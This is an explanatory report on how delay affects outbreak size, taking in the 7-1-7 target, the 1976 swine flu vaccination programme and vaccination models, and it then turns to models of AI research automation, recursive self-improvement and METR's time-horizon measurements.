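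A pass rate is also a poor measure of total delay. A country fails if it detects an outbreak in 8 days and completes its response the next day, but passes if it uses all the time allowed at each stage, 15 days in total.

### Delay and outbreak size in Uganda

Meeting the target matters only if faster detection, notification and response make outbreaks smaller. A study of 84 outbreaks in Uganda between 2017 and 2022, published in BMJ Global Health in November 2025, tested whether they do. According to Resolve to Save Lives' summary, *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025), slower detection was strongly associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks. Slower notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths, and the time to the initial response had no significant association with any of these outcomes.

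The more likely explanation for the second result, also given in the summary, is that people report large and severe outbreaks faster. This is confounding by severity, in which the danger of an outbreak affects both the delay and the number of cases. The result is therefore probably not a reason for officials to report outbreaks late.

Suppose that a severe disease causes 200 cases and a mild one causes 20 if clinics report them at once, and that each day of delay in notification adds 10% to an outbreak's cases. Clinics report the severe disease sooner because its patients are dying.

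| Disease | Days to notify | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0 | 200 |
| Severe | 2 | 242 |
| Mild | 4 | 29 |
| Mild | 8 | 43 |

For each disease, the outbreak that the clinic reported later was larger. But the two outbreaks with fast notification average 221 cases and the two with slow notification average 36, so combining the diseases makes delay look protective. Researchers can recover the true effect by comparing outbreaks of the same severity, if they can measure severity independently. Using the final number of deaths as the measure would remove part of the harm they are trying to estimate, because delay itself causes deaths.

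The detection result is in the expected direction, but confounding can affect it too, and in either direction. Severe diseases probably attract attention sooner, which would hide some of the harm from delay. Districts with weak clinics may detect outbreaks late and also treat patients badly, which would exaggerate that harm. Investigators may search harder for early cases when an outbreak is large, as they did for the Sudan virus, and so record a longer delay. If researchers count an outbreak's duration from its emergence, the duration includes the detection delay, so the two will rise together even if delay does no harm.

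The missing association with response time is only weak evidence that response speed doesn't matter. In the five-country study, officials usually started responding within a day of notification. If responses in the Uganda study were as uniformly fast, response times would have varied little, making an effect hard to detect in 84 outbreaks. Officials may also respond faster to the worst outbreaks, which would hide a benefit of speed in the same way as for notification.

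On its page about the target, Resolve to Save Lives nevertheless describes the study as statistical evidence that faster detection "leads to" fewer cases. The *Resource Library* of the 7-1-7 Alliance, the network that promotes the target, lists both Resolve and the Alliance among the organisations behind the paper. The result is consistent with faster detection reducing cases, but an association across outbreaks of many diseases can't establish that it does.

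Comparing outbreaks of a single disease in similar places removes some of these problems. *Association between delayed outbreak identification and SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality* compared COVID-19 outbreaks in care homes in Ontario, Canada, between March and November 2020. After adjustment for other differences, residents of homes that identified outbreaks late had 2.7 times the odds of infection within 30 days in the first wave and 3.6 times in the second. A simulation based on these data estimated that identifying every outbreak early would have prevented 29% of 7,698 cases and 31% of 2,219 deaths. Differences between diseases, which might explain the results from Uganda, cannot explain this one, but homes that identified outbreaks late may still have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how many staff were off sick.

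### What faster vaccination would gain

A model can change the delay and hold everything else constant, as Delport, Muellenmeister and colleagues (2026) did in *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks*. They simulated outbreaks of measles, cholera, yellow fever and meningococcal meningitis among 50,000 people, with 1,000 runs for each scenario. They fitted the models to 203 past outbreaks in low- and middle-income countries, where vaccination had started on average 75 to 120 days after the outbreak began. The table shows the share of cases that starting vaccination earlier would have averted for two of the diseases.

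| Vaccination starts after | Cholera (usual start: day 105) | Meningitis (usual start: day 75) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 80% | 35% |
| 30 days | 70% | 25% |
| 45 days | 55% | 15% |
| 60 days | 40% | 7% |

For measles and yellow fever, the benefit of a 15-day start depended heavily on how many people were already immune from routine vaccination. A 15-day start averted about 55% of measles cases where routine coverage was 50%, but only 8% where it was 90%. Even with low routine coverage, starting measles vaccination before day 60 brought almost no further benefit. The share of children the campaign reached mattered more than its speed, so a slightly later campaign that reaches remote villages may be better than a quick one that misses them.

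These gains are much smaller than unchecked exponential growth would imply. If a faster response averts 80% of cholera cases, the slow response allowed five times as many, which is 2.3 doublings in 90 days, or one every 39 days. Cholera can spread far faster than that at first, so growth in the model presumably slows long before vaccinators would usually arrive. For delays of several months, the delay formula therefore greatly overstates the benefit of a faster response.

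Delport and colleagues caution against treating the target as all or nothing. A country that cut its total time from 105 days to 45 would still miss the target, but in the cholera model it would avert more than half of the cases. The study measured only the total time from the start of an outbreak to vaccination, so it cannot show whether it is easier to save days in detection or in response. It also covers only one of the seven response actions.

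### Detection or response

A day saved counts equally in detection or response, so where a health ministry should spend its money depends on the disease. In the five-country study, diseases spread by insects and ticks went undetected for a median of 38 days, and officials completed their response in 4. For these diseases, better detection could save far more time than a faster response. Food- and waterborne diseases took 1 day to detect and 17 to respond to.

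Cholera is an extreme case. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* found that, across 76 outbreaks, a median of 5 days passed between the first patient's symptoms and detection, and 10 days before any response. Instant detection would save only 5 of the 105 days that vaccination usually took in the Burnet data. Funding vaccine delivery and coordination would probably save more time.

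The obstacles that officials named also point to different kinds of spending. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of 41). Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, where training is a more obvious remedy than new technology. The most common obstacle to response was a lack of money that officials could spend at once (9 of 56). After Nigeria set up a fund for outbreak investigations, the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2. Responding 4 days sooner halves an outbreak that doubles every 4 days. Nigeria's figures compare the periods before and after the fund began, so other improvements may have contributed.

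Slow laboratory confirmation was the most frequent obstacle overall, with 13 of 129 mentions spread across all three stages. Moussana and colleagues found that laboratories in the African region returned results within a day of receiving samples in only 48% of outbreaks, and the median turnaround for polio was 35 days. Faster laboratories would shorten both the detection delay and the response delay, so a ministry could justify paying for them without knowing which delay is longer.

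## The 1976 swine flu vaccination, an early response to an outbreak that did not spread

Officials who respond quickly will sometimes respond to an outbreak that would have died out anyway. In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the United States would vaccinate its whole population against a new influenza virus found at one army base. The virus never spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare paralysing illness.

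The next health secretary commissioned an official study of what had gone wrong, which Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) published as *The Swine Flu Affair*. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), David Sencer, who had directed the CDC, and Donald Millar, who had managed the programme there, admit several mistakes but defend the decision.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

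Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, resumed training recruits on 5 January 1976 after the holidays, and many of the new arrivals soon had respiratory illnesses. The state laboratory detected the Victoria strain, the ordinary influenza that winter, along with some viruses it could not identify. By 13 February three laboratories had independently identified these viruses as swine influenza. One of the viruses came from a soldier who had died on 4 February.

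*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 patients, including the soldier who died. Antibodies in recruits' blood suggested about 230 infections, or 142 on a stricter definition of a case. None of the nine patients investigators interviewed had been near pigs in the previous six months, so the virus was passing between people. But the last of the 13 entered the hospital on 9 February, four days before the laboratories identified the virus. Later searches on the base and in the surrounding area found only the Victoria strain.

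The virus alarmed officials because it resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 546,000 people in the United States according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Its surface proteins also differed sharply from those of the viruses then in circulation, and similar changes had preceded the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Many specialists believed that pandemics came about once a decade, so the next seemed nearly due.

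This evidence was thin. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review in which definite pandemics were 10 to 49 years apart. No laboratory test could show how dangerous the virus was, and related viruses had caused only mild illness in the 1920s.

### The reasons for not waiting

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They told Neustadt and Fineberg these estimates afterwards but did not compare them at the meeting.

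Their first argument for acting at once was about timing. The flu season was ending, so for the first time manufacturers could make a vaccine against a new strain before the next season. But they had just finished making the coming winter's vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs used to grow it. After that, they could not restart production for several months.

CDC staff also argued that stockpiled vaccine would come too late. Vaccination takes two weeks to protect someone, while infection causes illness within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country. In June, CDC officials estimated that a pandemic strain would be widespread in less than two months, while most vaccination programmes would take two to three months. If infections doubled every four days, for example, they would grow about 33,000-fold in two months.

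The officials weighed the risk of an unnecessary programme against the risk of a pandemic without one. Sencer argued in his memorandum of 13 March that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, described the reasoning as four cases: a pandemic or none, with a programme or without. Public health would suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme.

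Another adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine but hold it back until the virus reappeared. He asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. In his memorandum, Sencer asked for a single "go or no go" decision on both manufacture and mass vaccination, at an estimated cost of $134 million.

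Officials described the risk in stronger terms as the proposal moved up through the government. The memorandum called a pandemic a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans in 1976. Sencer and Millar say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the memorandum mentions it and its 450,000 American deaths among its opening facts. On 24 March Ford announced the programme with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the polio vaccines, beside him.

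### What happened to the programme

| Date in 1976 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 June | Officials report that a single dose works poorly in children |
| 30 June | Manufacturers lose their liability insurance and keep the vaccine in bulk |
| 12 August | Ford signs a law under which vaccine claims go to the federal government |
| 1 October | Vaccination begins |
| 11 October | Three elderly people die after vaccination in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspend their programmes |
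| Late November | Doctors in Minnesota and Alabama report Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination |
| 16 December | The government suspends the programme |

The Pittsburgh deaths were coincidental. Each day, about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die, so some will die soon after any mass vaccination. The CDC gave this figure only after the deaths had made the news.

Guillain-Barré syndrome, a spreading weakness that can become paralysis, was harder to dismiss. By January 1977 the CDC's data suggested that vaccination raised the risk elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, that means roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Sencer and Millar point out that closer monitoring may have found cases doctors would otherwise have missed, but say leading epidemiologists agreed there appeared to be an excess. A later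 review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, also gives about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated in 1976. It reports that later findings range from no proven link to one extra case per million.

Sencer and Millar argue that an epidemic would have made this risk look small beside the benefit. But that autumn doctors found only one case of swine flu, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

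The suspension also withheld protection against Victoria influenza, which was spreading. Manufacturers had mixed their Victoria vaccine, meant for elderly and chronically ill people, with the swine flu vaccine, so the government could not release one without the other. Victoria influenza broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, and in February the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, allowed the combined vaccine for high-risk groups.

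### When a weak signal justifies acting

A simple calculation shows how the chance of growth, the cost of acting and the cost of waiting affect the decision. Suppose that an outbreak has a probability p of growing. Acting now costs A whether it grows or not. If it grows, it still does harm H despite the early response. If officials wait one doubling time, they learn whether it is growing and act only if it is, but by then the harm has doubled. The expected costs are

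act now: A + p × H

wait: p × (A + 2H)

Acting now is cheaper when

p > A / (A + H)

H is also the harm added by waiting one more doubling time, because the total rises from H to 2H. The table gives the lowest probability of growth at which acting now causes less expected harm than waiting. All the inputs are illustrative and measured in deaths or equivalent harm.

| Cost of acting | Waiting costs 500 | Waiting costs 2,000 | Waiting costs 10,000 |
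|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 33% | 9% |

A cost of 100 is close to the number of deaths expected from vaccinating all 213 million Americans, using the later estimate of 1 death per 2 million vaccinations. With a waiting cost of 2,000 and a 2% chance of growth, the expected cost is 140 for acting now and 82 for waiting. At a 20% chance, it is 500 for acting now and 820 for waiting. Some of the advisers' private estimates favored acting and others favored waiting, so discussing the numbers could have changed their recommendation.

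In March 1976 officials believed the vaccine was safe, so vaccinating people seemed to carry almost no health risk. If the harm is zero, the formula gives a threshold of zero, so any chance of a pandemic justifies vaccination. Mathews reasoned this way, telling Neustadt and Fineberg that a probability above zero was "enough for action if you know in time". But vaccinating everyone would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, taken staff from other health programmes and put the CDC's reputation at risk. If these harms together were equivalent to 1,000 deaths, the threshold in the middle column would be 33%.

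The prospect of a severe pandemic lowers the probability at which vaccination is justified. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, and in one like 1918, each doubling time of delay could have led to far more than 10,000 deaths. Someone who took that possibility seriously could reasonably have wanted to vaccinate at a 1% probability of a pandemic.

Probabilities should also change as evidence arrives. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and a spreading virus would have had an 80% chance of being detected by July. When nobody found it, the chance of a pandemic would have fallen to about 2%. With only a 50% chance of detection, it would still have fallen to about 5%. But on 19 July, when Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, his chief health adviser said that a pandemic remained possible and its probability unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg remark that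 an "unknown" probability cannot fall, though most specialists thought the odds were falling every week.

The calculation assumes that one doubling time is enough to show whether an outbreak is growing. Surveillance may take much longer, especially outside the flu season, and waiting is less useful if it reveals little.

### Separating manufacture from vaccination

The egg supply set a deadline for manufacture, but the government did not have to decide in March whether to vaccinate in the autumn. Neustadt and Fineberg think it should have made these decisions separately. Starting manufacture would also have reduced the harm from waiting to vaccinate. If infections double every four days, stockpiled vaccine that shortens the response by four weeks avoids seven doublings, a 128-fold increase in infections.

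In a staged response, officials take cheap or reversible steps on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before taking steps they cannot undo. The table shows an illustrative plan for 1976, using side-effect rates that were estimated later.

| Step | Cost if no epidemic follows | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for more cases | Some laboratory and staff time | One unusual virus |
| Make and test vaccine, settle liability, train vaccinators | About $100 million, mostly for unused vaccine | Spread between people at one site |
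| Vaccinate 40 million high-risk people | About 20 deaths from side effects | A second outbreak |
| Vaccinate everyone | About 100 deaths from side effects | Outbreaks in several places, or severe illness |

Making the vaccine was the most expensive item in the 1976 budget, but unused vaccine harms nobody. Vaccinating people cost the government less but could not be undone. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, could have started the vaccinations.

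Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, recommended in 1977 that the health department establish points for formal re-evaluation when it has to act on very limited data. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg answer that officials had nothing to measure against in June and July, because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the March decision. They recommend starting with Alexander's question of what evidence would change the course, and to what.

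Publicity made it even harder to change course. Ford had promised vaccine for every American, and Sencer and Millar concede that a presidential initiative is more difficult to modify or stop. They also think his televised involvement was a mistake because it made the programme look political.

Whether staging would have worked depends mainly on how fast vaccination could follow a trigger. In June, Sabin, who had supported the programme in March, proposed training local volunteers to vaccinate an area in one or two days. The CDC's staff rejected stockpiling, but their study assumed that clinics would have to recruit new workers and would close on Sundays. Some state officials later claimed they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a new outbreak. The programme reached only about a fifth of Americans in eleven weeks, which supports the CDC's doubts. But people had less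 reason to get vaccinated without an epidemic, and some small states still reached 80% of adults. A trigger can also come late, as in Seattle in 2020, where the coronavirus spread for about four weeks before anyone detected it.

### Was the decision reasonable at the time?

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, overreaction is better than underreaction. They based their case for the vaccine's safety on years of influenza vaccination and on military vaccines that had contained a related strain without documented harm. A trial was very unlikely to reveal the Guillain-Barré risk, since a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing among 3,000 volunteers. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne likewise maintains that he based his support for immediate vaccination on the science available in an unprecedented situation.

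This is a good defence of making the vaccine in March, but a weaker one of starting mass vaccination in October, after more than seven months without another outbreak. Other governments with much the same evidence had chosen smaller programmes. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating half the population. Those countries had less money and manufacturing capacity, which may partly explain their caution. Neustadt and Fineberg accept starting manufacture at the first hint of a killer virus, but conclude that vaccinating everyone without "manifest danger" was a mistake.

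## Whether AI research capability grows the way an infection does

Health officials in 1976 and 2020 could assume that infections would grow exponentially at first if a virus spread unchecked, and they only had to estimate how fast. Some AI researchers expect AI systems' ability to do AI research to grow similarly, because each system can help build the next. They disagree about the form this growth would take, which determines how much a delay matters.

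The proposed loop starts with AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development. At Anthropic, a leading AI company, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A better system can do more of the research, or do it faster or more cheaply, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. The extra research then produces a still better system.

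The effective research workforce could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If a system could do expert-level work using that many tokens, the same computers would do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

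Such a loop does not guarantee exponential growth, because research also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. If the growing difficulty outweighs the feedback, each doubling of AI progress takes longer than the last and growth fades. If the two balance exactly, growth is exponential. If the feedback is stronger, each doubling takes less time than the last. A three-month delay therefore spans fewer and fewer doublings in a fading loop, the same number at any time in an exponential one, and more and more in an accelerating one.

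### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this balance as a recursive reproduction number,

R_AI = χ × a / σ

In the formula R_AI = χa/σ, a is the recursive gain, the amount by which a small improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system is χ, and the rate at which further progress gets harder is σ. If an improvement would make later research 6% more productive, half of that gain reaches the next system, and the remaining problems become 2% harder, then R_AI is 0.5 × 6 / 2, or 1.5. When R_AI is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, much as an outbreak grows when its reproduction number is above 1.

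As with an epidemic, the speed of growth depends on both the reproduction number, R_AI, and how long an improvement takes to lead to better research, which Burtsev sets at six months in his examples. However much money and computing power a company adds, the effect of an improvement cannot grow faster than ln(R_AI) divided by this time. With his six-month figure, the effect takes at least six months to double if R_AI is 2, and at least 1.9 years if R_AI is 1.2.

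Just above the threshold, growth can be far slower than this limit. At the starting pace and difficulty of Burtsev's examples, the effect of an improvement would take about 87 years to double if R_AI were 1.1. He therefore argues that R_AI can pass 1 before any acceleration shows. Fast progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, does not show that R_AI has passed 1 either, because in his basic model more researchers and more computing power speed up progress without changing R_AI.

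The next table gives Burtsev's example scenarios. He measures capability on a scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of current research methods). He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of task, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, which roughly matches the median answer in expert surveys. His formula gives the highest R_AI in each row.

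| Recursive gain a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

When the gain is 3, R_AI barely exceeds 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, but AGI still comes 11 years sooner than without feedback. In every scenario R_AI eventually drops towards zero, because the difficulty of progress grows without bound as capability approaches its limit of 1. A breakthrough that moves this limit could start another period of growth. Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct measurements constrain them, so the years are not forecasts.

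R_AI can also be above 1 for an industry but below 1 for every company in it, if companies learn from each other. Suppose that each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Each laboratory's loop would fade on its own, but the pair has an R_AI of 1.2.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use published data to estimate whether AI has reached a similar threshold, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and their condition multiplies three quantities:

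(return to research) × (gain in research per index point) × (index points per gain in efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half the computing power to train a system to the same level. The return to research is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that both have tripled each year. They also estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points. (The factor is e, which suits their logarithmic scale.) To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, so each point must add about 15%.

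They then roughly estimate how much each point has added so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Gains of 15% per point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive.

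Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average, and later points may have added more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

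The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on the size of the models and how much of the training process the estimates cover. At tenfold growth, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate but above the figures from METR's survey. Slower growth in efficiency or faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Comparing the 9% estimate with the 15% threshold therefore gives moderate evidence at best that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

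### What a delay costs when doublings shorten

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once AI systems did all of the research. They use a standard model from the economics of innovation,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra progress extra researchers produce, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if their ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

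Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9, using historical data from three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which growth would fade.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency. The table shows the effect of a 4.5-month delay at different times in this model.

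| Doublings so far | Months since full automation | Length of next doubling (months) | Doublings during a 4.5-month delay | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.8-fold |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| 4 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| 5 | 14.1 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 560-fold |

The same delay spans one doubling at the start and about nine after five doublings. The second figure is sensitive to rounding, and a ratio of exactly 76% raises it to almost eleven. In this model, software quality becomes infinite after 19 months, and a delay that begins in month 14 ends just before then. Chan and colleagues point out that such models break down near their limit, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested the models only against growth of a few percent a year. The early rows of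 the table are therefore more credible than the later ones.

The result depends heavily on r. If r were 0.73, the bottom of one of the intervals, and β stayed the same, each doubling would take 21% longer than the last. A 4.5-month delay after five doublings would then span 0.4 doublings instead of nine. The value of r also determines how soon progress becomes ten times as fast as today. Chan and colleagues calculate about 17 months with their averages, but it would take about 31 months if r were 1.2 and 9 months if r were 1.9.

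Ho and Whitfill's data come from years in which companies were also rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to computing power instead. This would make estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

The model also counts researchers without regard to their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. If numbers cannot replace talent, cheaper copies of the same system add less than the model assumes. Chan and colleagues note that more capable systems would then add more than it assumes.

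### The time it takes to go round the loop

A new system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can speed up research, whereas the shortening doublings assume that each improvement does so at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, a term he borrows partly from the study of disease. He proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, since each round can multiply capability by more than the round before.

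A late delay causes a much smaller loss when the generation time is fixed. Training runs can now take three months or more. Suppose that the loop in Chan and colleagues' model completed one cycle every three months, with research continuing at a constant pace in between. Software quality would then grow about 18-fold in 18 months, compared with about 1,900-fold in the continuous model. A six-month delay starting in month 12 would lose 1.8 doublings instead of 7.2.

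Companies may be able to shorten the loop by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues do not know how far these methods can go.

### Limits from compute, data and human judgement

Researchers need computing power to test new ideas. If the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot sustain an accelerating loop. Nobody knows whether it does. Researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from small experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help little until companies also add computing power.

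Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. AI research offers quick feedback of this kind, whereas biology often needs slow laboratory work. The loop could therefore accelerate in a few fields while others lag.

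Parts of the research process that AI cannot improve may also cut a period of acceleration short. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55%, and no further improvement can reduce it below 50%, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads to new tasks fast enough. Their model also includes a second loop, in which a larger economy pays for more research.

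Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will make progress more linear than exponential. He thinks AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers combine many ideas and judge trade-offs between them. He recalls that during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, people were very enthusiastic about tools for automating the design of machine learning models, but the tools never changed his job.

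Lambert also expects little benefit from running thousands of similar agents at once, because they tend to propose similar solutions and the people directing them run out of good tasks. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that limits the speed-up from doing work in parallel. If AI could do 90% of the research instantly, the remaining 10% would still take as long as before, so research would be at most ten times as fast. Companies would still have to decide which projects get expensive computing power.

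Under linear growth, capability rises by the same amount in each month of delay instead of multiplying. Lambert bases his case on his experience of building models and does not estimate how strong the frictions are. He could be right about today's systems but wrong about later ones that are better at choosing research problems.

### Whether measured capabilities grow exponentially

Researchers also dispute whether AI's progress so far has been exponential. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes half the time. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later measurements suggest a doubling about every three months since 2024. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve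 as well as an exponential. An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, then passes a turning point and levels off. They fitted one to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that the turning point came on 6 June 2025.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison is biased toward the S-curve, because METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a small percentage error on a recent model counts for more than a large one on an early model. They acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

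They also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training into AI models in 2024. Multiplying the two curves produces growth that looks exponential, because reasoning improves rapidly as basic abilities level off. In this model, the turning points are November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another advance as large as reasoning, progress would then flatten.

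Later measurements contradict the single S-curve, which would level off at a horizon of a few hours, twice its height at the turning point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The two-part model is harder to reject because it predicts nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet reliably measure the horizons that could decide between the two models.

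## How developers and evaluators watch for AI that speeds up AI research

Outside evaluators test what AI systems can do, and AI companies can also watch how their own research changes as staff hand more of it to those systems. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic argued that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Both kinds of measurement cover only part of the research process, and their results reach the public weeks or months late.

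### How METR builds its time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method behind its widely shared chart. METR starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It times skilled contractors on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times on each task as that task's length. If nobody finishes a task, a researcher estimates its length. An AI system then tries each task six times.

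METR assumes that the chance of success p falls smoothly as the task length t increases:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the chance is 50%. The system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 0.6, for example, a system with a 12-hour horizon reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less.

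The horizon measures how hard tasks are, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

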